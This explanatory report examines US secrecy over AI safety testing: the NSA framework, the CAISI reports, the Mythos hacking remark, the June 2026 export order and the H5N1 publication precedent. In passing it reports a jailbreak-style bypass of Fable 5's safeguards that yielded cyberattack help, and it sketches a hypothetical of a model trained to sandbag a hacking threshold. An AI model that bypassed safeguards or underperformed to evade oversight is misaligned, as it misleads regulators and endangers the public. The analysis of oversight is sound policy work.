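A report can also go unpublished for political reasons, without being classified. *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, published by Wired in August 2025, describes a two-day exercise that NIST helped run in October 2024. Teams of researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal data. NIST never published the report on the exercise. Wired's unnamed sources said it was one of several NIST AI documents held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

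### Executive Order 14409

Section 1 of the White House order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns.

Section 2 tells agencies to defend military and civilian government networks, and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If this works, the public will get safer software from the government's knowledge of AI hacking, even without seeing any test results.

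Section 3(a) gives officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. Liu reads it as both in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but need not tell the public anything, including which models are covered.

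Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, which the order does not classify. Under the framework, developers can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

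The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If Osprey's developer takes part and its trusted partners are the vetted customers who get the model on 7 June 2027, the government could have Osprey from 8 May. On 7 June, California's SB 53 would require the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but the NSA's result for the same model could stay classified for years.

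Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models, so developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the government could miss dangerous models if major developers do decline, or if the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

Under Section 4, the attorney general must prioritise crimes involving AI-assisted hacking. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital denied early access couldn't use the order to sue.

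CAISI doesn't appear anywhere in the order. The director of NIST appears in Section 3 only as someone to consult.

### The reported halt at CAISI

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited this article and brought up reports that CAISI had instructions to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

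If so, CAISI still published some assessments despite the instructions. On 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. The full 21-page version is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

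These releases would fit a narrower instruction to stop publishing about American models. But NIST's list of the centre's announcements shows no full report on an American model since the joint tests of 2024, so it is hard to tell what the instruction changed. It may have stopped reports that CAISI was about to publish, or merely confirmed its usual practice. In a small sign of greater caution, the text of the Kimi K3 report gives scores for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, although CAISI had named GPT-5.5 in May.

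Treating open-weight models differently is reasonable because anyone can test them, so secrecy would hide little. Still, the result is lopsided, because Americans can read their government's findings about weak safeguards on Chinese models but not on the American models they are more likely to use at work.

By October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press article of 8 November, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, given the reports of July and September. The article also cited two former government officials, speaking anonymously, who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

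Critics told AP they feared the White House might alter or soften findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. An informal arrangement leaves few records, so outsiders would struggle to detect any interference. But the centre may also publish little because it is small and badly disrupted. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. One director lasted days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

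The centre still publishes advice on testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives outsiders until 22 February 2027 to respond. Outsiders can influence the government's advice to developers on testing, but they can't see the results of its own tests of American models.

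### What leaked about the framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but wouldn't say what was in it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official acknowledged that some information was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

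Officials went through the framework with a group of companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three sources who said that the White House did not plan to publish it. That left other companies, researchers and allied governments guessing. Unnamed people briefed on the meetings then gave some of the contents to a reporter, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* lists them:

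- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
- The government will keep submitted models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- "Employees" will have limited access to a model during the 30-day review.
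- Officials from several agencies will take part in the review.

Axios also reported that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who also said the framework left key terms undefined. This somewhat supports Axios's account, although both reporters may have spoken to the same person.

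The limit on employees is much less clear, because Axios didn't specify whose employees it meant. Nolan took it to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop using a model while the government reviewed it, which would be a big change because developers often use models internally for months before release. But the limit may simply restrict which officials can use the model, since Trump's order calls for protection against insider risks when the government has access. The text of the framework would probably resolve this.

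Testing a nearly finished model lets officials see roughly what customers will get. But it leaves little time to fix problems and misses dangers that arise during internal testing, as the Hugging Face attack did.

Excluding open models is also odd for a security programme, since it leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary review would do little about those models anyway, because their developers are unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

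### The lawsuit over the framework

The framework was still secret in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. That month the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to obtain it. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* (2026) reported the group's concern that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI.

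The government responded quickly with 132 pages, but it had blacked out almost everything of interest. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed little beyond the involvement of two officials, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret criteria known to only a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption" and avoidable mistakes. Her argument is about what secrecy makes possible, and the redacted pages are not evidence for or against it.

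The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to release key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* is based on a letter from the office to Protect Democracy.

Since the order doesn't classify the framework, the government probably needs other legal grounds to withhold it. Freedom-of-information law has exemptions for internal deliberations and confidential business information, which could cover drafts, emails and companies' comments. The finished framework would be harder to describe as internal deliberation, because officials have already gone through it with the companies that will use it.

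### Four kinds of secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend for test questions, because a hacking test may contain working attacks that criminals could copy, and developers who knew the questions could train their models on the answers. CAISI's DeepSeek report was more informative because some of its questions were private. CAISI still published the scores, so the government can keep test questions secret and release the results.

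The case for a secret threshold is weaker. Suppose the NSA's threshold is a 20% success rate at taking over a company network, and Osprey scores 30%. A developer that knew the threshold could train Osprey to fail this kind of test until it scored 19%, while keeping most of its real ability. Secrecy makes this cheating harder, but it also prevents companies from planning and the public from knowing whether officials have moved the threshold to help a favoured company. The government could solve most of the planning problem by describing the threshold in words, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" level, and keeping the exact score secret.

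By contrast, an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing procedures such as how a company applies for review, who can see its model or what makes an organisation a trusted partner. A few details, such as where the government stores models, need protection. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive information about models in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Officials could redact those details and publish the rest.

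If the NSA announced that Osprey could break into most hospital networks, criminals would know which model to steal or jailbreak before the hospitals could protect themselves. Semafor argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on cyberattack and cyberdefence, which it would reasonably want to keep private. For example, the NSA might want to use a new ability against a foreign network before the network's owner learned that the ability existed.

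Semafor nevertheless accepts that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, and notes that the US has no secret safety tests for drugs or cars. AP similarly compares AI testing with the government's crash tests, whose results are public. The comparison works well for test procedures but less well for results, because AI test results could help someone misuse a model, whereas crash-test results don't help anyone crash a car.

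Most of the need to keep a test result secret ends once defenders have patched their software, and may end sooner if another government publishes similar results. AISI released detailed results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model's launch. If the NSA has similar results for the same model, classifying them protects very little.

### Objections and proposals for reform

Budd's objection is mainly about research and competition with China. He argued that CAISI's publications help American researchers and companies, citing its DeepSeek reports as examples. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the two agencies work together, with CAISI publishing "to the extent possible". The White House could do this without changing the order. CAISI has since published three more reports on Chinese models, which may meet part of Budd's request, though there is no evidence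 that his letter was the reason.

Nolan reports that some smaller and open-source developers fear losing customers to closed models that seem to have government approval. Others think leaving open models out could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer hurdles. Even companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review. The government could answer them by publishing the eligibility rules, with hardly any risk to security.

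The framework has critics who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, objected that a rulebook to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Section 3(c) forbids compulsory licensing, but companies may still feel obliged to take part if customers or officials expect it. Companies also had a reason to stay on good terms with the government, which had made Anthropic suspend access to a model in June.

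The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would keep the classified test. First, the Defense Department would bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Liu argues that the NSA currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. These centres already have secure facilities and relevant staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

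This would probably make the test more accurate, but the centres would not be fully independent, because they work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA belongs to that department. They would also report in secret, so the public would have to trust two groups of cleared experts instead of one.

Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A small electricity company could then find out whether it qualified for early access to a model like Osprey, and a rejected one could question the decision. This proposal would take fewer resources and do more for the public, because it would show them an important part of the framework without revealing anything about the test.

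The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would go further by putting oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Nolan quotes its co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, as arguing that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency can usually disclose more than the NSA, but it may not do so, as CAISI was a civilian agency when it left most of its evaluations unpublished. A law meant to inform the public would also need to specify which results the agency must publish and when.

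## The NSA test remark and the unexplained export order of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, nine days after President Trump gave the NSA the central role in classified AI testing, a US senator publicly described what one government test had found. The next day, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. The government published neither a report on the test nor a full explanation of the order. Most of the public information comes from a few letters, Anthropic's statements and anonymous sources.

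### From a test to a "confirmed breach"

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the remark at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. The Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, who came from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute, so none of them could confirm or correct what he said about the NSA.

Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of AI models. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes him at more length than most news reports. He said "thank God it was Anthropic", and recalled the head of the NSA saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He worried about what would happen under voluntary testing if a less ethical chief executive had such a model.

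Warner was paraphrasing a private summary of the test from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) points out that Rudd spent his career in special operations, not hacking or signals intelligence. He could still be right, but a non-specialist might use "broke into" as shorthand for several different results. It is also unclear whether "our" systems meant the NSA's, the Pentagon's or the whole government's.

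The Economist quoted the sentence accurately on 14 June. Yellow's *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral* reports that hardly anyone noticed for about a week. Then social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", though nobody had reported a breach or a confirmation. The article's author, Shashank Joshi, replied that reading the remark literally would be a mistake, since the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that he said he had quoted it to convey the model's power, but that "it was a mistake not to have added caveats".

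News sites made smaller changes. The headline of Mishra (2026), *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, dropped "almost" and replaced "our" with "US NSA". Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* moved the hearing to the Intelligence Committee, where a remark about the NSA would sound more authoritative. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* made a useful correction by adding that the break-in happened in a red-team test, an exercise in which an organisation attacks its own defences. But its headline also presented the remark as shedding light on the export order, although Warner spoke a day before the order existed.

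On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest version, which KIRO 7 carried as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

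The choice of verb can change the meaning of a reported test result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the NSA tries Osprey on 20 classified systems. Osprey finds at least one flaw in 18 of them within hours, and after a week it has taken control of two. A general could truthfully tell a senator that Osprey found flaws in almost all the systems within hours. If the senator repeats this but says "broke into" instead of "found flaws in", he overstates the number of break-ins ninefold and also gets the time wrong.

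Something like this may have happened with Warner's remark, but the official's account doesn't prove it. The official left open whether Mythos exploited any flaws later, and the article doesn't address whether "almost all" was right. The official was also a single anonymous source speaking for a government with reason to play down weaknesses in its networks, and Warner had reason to make the result sound dramatic.

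Even where editors had adopted the correction, it didn't fully replace the original claim. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) uses the cautious version in its headline, but the line underneath still quotes the NSA chief as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", as if he had said it in public. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim.

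### What an NSA summary could have settled

Even basic facts about the test are uncertain. Virtual Uncle writes, without citing a source, that the NSA used replicas of its networks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes agencies running the model against their own classified environments.

It is also unclear which version of Mythos the NSA tested. Yellow described the model as three days old, which would make it Mythos 5, released on 9 June. But Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was already using the earlier Mythos Preview. The test probably involved Mythos Preview, since two days would have been very little time to test Mythos 5, brief Rudd and then brief Warner.

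The NSA could have cleared up much of this in half a page:

| Fact in the summary | What it would settle | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | Which model the result applies to | Almost nothing |
| Live networks or copies | Whether the model was loose among real secrets | Little |
| Flaws found, or also exploited | Whether "broke into" was true | If exploited, that the defences had failed |
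| Starting access, tools and human help | Whether an outsider could do the same | Little, if described in general terms |
| Number of systems tested and number with flaws | Whether "almost all" was true | How weak the networks were overall |
| Whether staff had fixed the flaws | Whether the danger remained | If not, a reason to attack soon |

The last two facts are sensitive enough that the NSA could reasonably have withheld them until its staff had made repairs. The others would have told a foreign spy very little, especially after Warner's remark. A spy who believed him already thought that most of the country's classified systems could be broken into in hours, and a careful summary might have made them look safer.

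The NSA may have had another reason for silence. If an agency comments whenever a test looks less alarming than the rumours, people will draw conclusions when it refuses to comment. This is a real problem, but the NSA's silence didn't avoid it entirely, because an official gave AP the most important qualification within twelve days. If the NSA had published the same sentence under its own name, readers would have known who was responsible for it.

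### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

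Straight Arrow reports that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to an AI model instead of hardware. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions. They wrote in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that they understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same capability and what would get the order lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered a classified session for any secret material.

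### Amazon's report of a bypass

Both sides accept that a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards was involved. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help with cyberattacks. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote on X that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei had declined.

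In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an anonymous senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The official also said that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached, but the source denied that there had been a retreat. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports a remark by Trump that is hard to reconcile with the official's account. A week after the order, he said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and responded very quickly.

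The more important disagreement is technical. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic denies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same.

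That is fairly strong evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not uniquely dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, because Anthropic compared the models only on the examples in the report. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and its first statement had mentioned only minor, already known flaws and left out the exploit code. Amazon could have helped settle the matter, but a spokesperson said the company doesn't share details of such discussions with governments.

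More than 100 outside cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, writing that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Many of them regularly used other models for security work, so they could compare them with Mythos. But as defenders, they also wanted access to the best tools.

The bypass explains why officials were worried about Fable 5 but not why they responded with an export order. An American criminal could have used a bypass as easily as a foreign one, yet the order applied only to foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Officials may have used export controls because they were the quickest legal tool available. They may also have treated the two models as one product, since a serious bypass of Fable 5 could expose the abilities of the underlying model.

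### Suspected access from China

Concern about who was using the models would better explain an order against foreigners. The CyberSec Guru traces this explanation, through other outlets, to the Washington Post and Wired. In that account, officials became alarmed when SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company they suspected of having ties to China, got access to Mythos 5 through Glasswing. TechYes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026), a copy of a news report, describes suspected access by a group linked to China and the fear that China could train its own model on the answers.

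The White House did not confirm this report, and Sacks did not mention China in his post. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the government had not raised China in their discussions of the export controls. Officials might have kept such a suspicion from the company, particularly if it came from spying, but the press accounts contained no evidence that readers could examine.

The official letters provide a small clue to the reason for the order. Lutnick later wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", which in export control usually means the risk that something reaches a person who isn't supposed to have it. The House members understood the order to rest on a rule about use by foreign military intelligence. Both details fit either a fear of Chinese access or a serious bypass, since a foreign spy could use a bypass, and an export-control letter would probably contain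 this sort of language whatever had prompted the order.

### Retaliation or pressure

The third explanation, from outside observers, was Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes that the export order raised questions about whether the feud had played a role, and that allies of the administration denied that it had.

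The evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic got an immediate order, whereas OpenAI got a request. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The difference could reflect hostility to Anthropic or just timing, because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 wasn't. OpenAI's case also makes it less likely that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic.

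They may instead have wanted to show companies what could happen if they ignored the new testing scheme. Prospect suggested that companies that didn't "voluntarily" comply might be treated the same way. Several of Fox Business's sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for Trump's order of 2 June. This motive seems more plausible than simple revenge, though the Brennan Center points out that the classified testing process could not yet have been running when Anthropic released the model.

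Amazon's report is the best-supported trigger, since both sides acknowledge it. No one can tell from the public record how much the other motives contributed, and officials in different departments may have supported the order for different reasons.

### How the order ended

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, the date by which House members had wanted answers, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, allowing organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that appropriate safeguards were in place and that he could change the list "at any time". Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

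On 30 June a second letter stated that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic said stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for research.

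The fullest public account is still the 30 June post by Anthropic, the company that the order affected. Even the government's technical view reached the public through Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that good, the order looks harder to justify. But readers can't tell when CAISI reached this view, what its tests covered, or whether the NSA agreed.

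### What Commerce could have published

The Commerce Department could have answered most of the House members' questions in a few sentences, without describing how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It could have said that a company had reported a way to do so, whether government testers had confirmed it, and whether the technique gave users anything that other public models didn't. It could also have said that it would lift the order once a fix had passed a specified test.

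Such a summary might have encouraged people to look for the bypass. But Sacks and Anthropic had both made its existence public within two days, so the department's confirmation would have revealed almost nothing new.

Concern about China is a better reason for secrecy. If officials suspected a particular organisation, naming it could have warned the people under suspicion, revealed how the government knew, or damaged an innocent company. The department could have said it was also concerned about foreign access and left the details for the classified session. SK Telecom's name reached the press anyway, without an official accusation that the company could answer.

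A summary could not have settled whether officials acted out of spite, because they would have denied it either way. Test results for several companies' models would have been more useful. If GPT-5.5 could do everything that Fable 5 did in Amazon's report and the government left it alone, the department would have had to explain why the two models were treated differently.

### Allied governments

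The order treated allies the same as adversaries. AISI also lost access, just after the head of its red team had reported "substantial progress" towards a broad bypass of Fable 5. The order cut off one of the few outside groups that could have helped judge the problem.

The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, some in the middle of vital research. The immediate damage was probably smaller than this suggests, because the two models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had received access to the older Mythos Preview. The CyberSec Guru, citing Bloomberg, notes that some of the earliest testers kept that access throughout.

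The damage to trust was more serious. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call and urged support for European AI companies. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that foreign governments might conclude that they shouldn't build their future on American AI. Kerry (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that the administration would need a more transparent policy to build trust in American AI abroad.

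American organisations also regained access to Mythos 5 first. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models.

The missing explanation was a practical problem for allies such as Britain because the right response depended on the reason for the order. If the bypass was serious, British hospitals needed to watch for new kinds of attack. If the concern was a partner with links to China, the British government needed to check who else had access. If the order was mainly about Washington's quarrel with one company, it made sense to sign a contract with a second supplier.

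## Publishing findings while withholding dangerous details

In 2011, long before the dispute over Fable 5, biologists and security officials tried to publish a finding without its dangerous details. Two laboratories had made versions of a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. A US advisory board asked the scientists to leave out the details, then changed its mind just over three months later.

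### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections. It hardly ever spread from person to person, and scientists didn't know whether it could evolve to do so easily. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a version that spread between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu studies. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion using a different method.

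Alarming descriptions spread months before anyone could read the papers. Cohen (2012) recounts in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* that the conference newspaper quoted Fouchier as saying the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November, Fouchier told *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The New York Times called it a "doomsday virus", and ABC News reported that airborne infection had killed all 40 exposed ferrets.

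The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, reviewed both papers in private. On 20 December 2011 it announced that it had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but the scientists and journals agreed to comply.

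The next day, Fouchier told the news agency AFP that the threat was "not as big as everybody thinks", because copying the work would take a large, highly skilled team and specialised facilities (*Killer flu virus threat over-hyped*, 2011). Readers had no data to help them choose between this and what he had said in November.

On 29 February 2012, at a public meeting in Washington, he gave a much milder account of the virus, saying that it had not killed any ferrets that caught it through the air and that it spread less well than seasonal flu. Anthony Fauci, whose agency had funded both studies, said this was mostly a clearer explanation of old data. Seven of the board's 23 members told *Science* that their views hadn't changed so far. One of them, Arturo Casadevall, pointed out that the virus could still spread between mammals and might evolve unpredictably.

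### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised papers, questioned both scientists and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The two sides disagreed about both the danger and the benefits of Fouchier's paper:

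| Question | The 12 who favoured publication | The 6 who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Probably not, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the virus spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain |
| Would it help public health? | It might improve monitoring of wild viruses and decisions about vaccine stockpiles | Perhaps, but not soon, and it might distract monitors from more important natural changes |
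| What would secrecy cost? | It could damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic | Cooperation matters, but most benefits of sharing the data would not come soon |

The majority still wanted the paper to leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, thought officials had steered the result. CIDRAP News, which he published, described his leaked letter of complaint in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He argued that the technical experts who advised the board did similar research and had a stake in the outcome, and that the security briefing ignored the risk of careless scientists copying the work, but he did not allege a sinister motive. The National Institutes of Health rejected the charge of bias and warned that the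 US might appear to be withholding health information from the countries most at risk, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

The public learned more about the quarrel from the leaked letter than from the vote count. The letter also revealed that Fouchier had a further result that was not in his paper. The board's official report, released a day or two later, seemed to allude to the same result without identifying it (CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012)), so the board probably wanted to keep it quiet.

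The US health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### What secrecy did to the perceived danger

In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) blames the secrecy of the review for false assumptions, inaccurate leaks and reporting errors, which the board couldn't correct because its members had promised confidentiality. She criticizes this secrecy even though she had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper.

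The virus seemed less frightening once people learned how well it spread and whether infected ferrets died. Nobody could have learned how to make it from those results. The scientists could have published them in December without the methods, which might have spared the public more than two months of exaggerated claims. So before removing a detail, an editor should ask both whether it would help an attacker and whether readers will overestimate the danger without it.

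Secrecy may also have come too late. The biodefence expert Richard Ebright told Scientific American that restricting publication was "utterly futile" because many flu scientists had already seen the results. He gives a good reason not to expect perfect secrecy, but a result known to a few dozen flu specialists is still harder for an attacker to get than one published in a journal.

It is difficult to say which side was right about the benefits. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* reports that officials in parts of Asia and the Middle East later used results from this kind of research to monitor and plan for pandemics. That supports the majority, although the claim covers many studies, not just these two papers.

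The board had hoped that trusted scientists could get the missing details privately. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, partly because of US and Dutch export rules. AI developers have had more time to prepare.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum divides the contents of biological evaluations into three tiers. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers. Tier 3 is for the few people responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer's staff and, where appropriate, a security agency. The tiers date from March 2025, and the Forum's *Publications* lists no revision since.

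Suppose Osprey's developer wants to know whether the model could help beginners work out why a laboratory procedure has failed. The developer hires biologists to write 80 private questions. With its safeguards off, Osprey answers 50 correctly, or 62.5%, while biologists with PhDs average 40%. With its safeguards on, Osprey refuses every question until a contractor finds a jailbreak, after which it answers 45 correctly.

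| Part of the evaluation (all invented) | Forum's tier | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and general method | 1 | All of it |
| Overall scores | 1, unless the result itself is too sensitive | 62.5% for Osprey, 40% for the experts |
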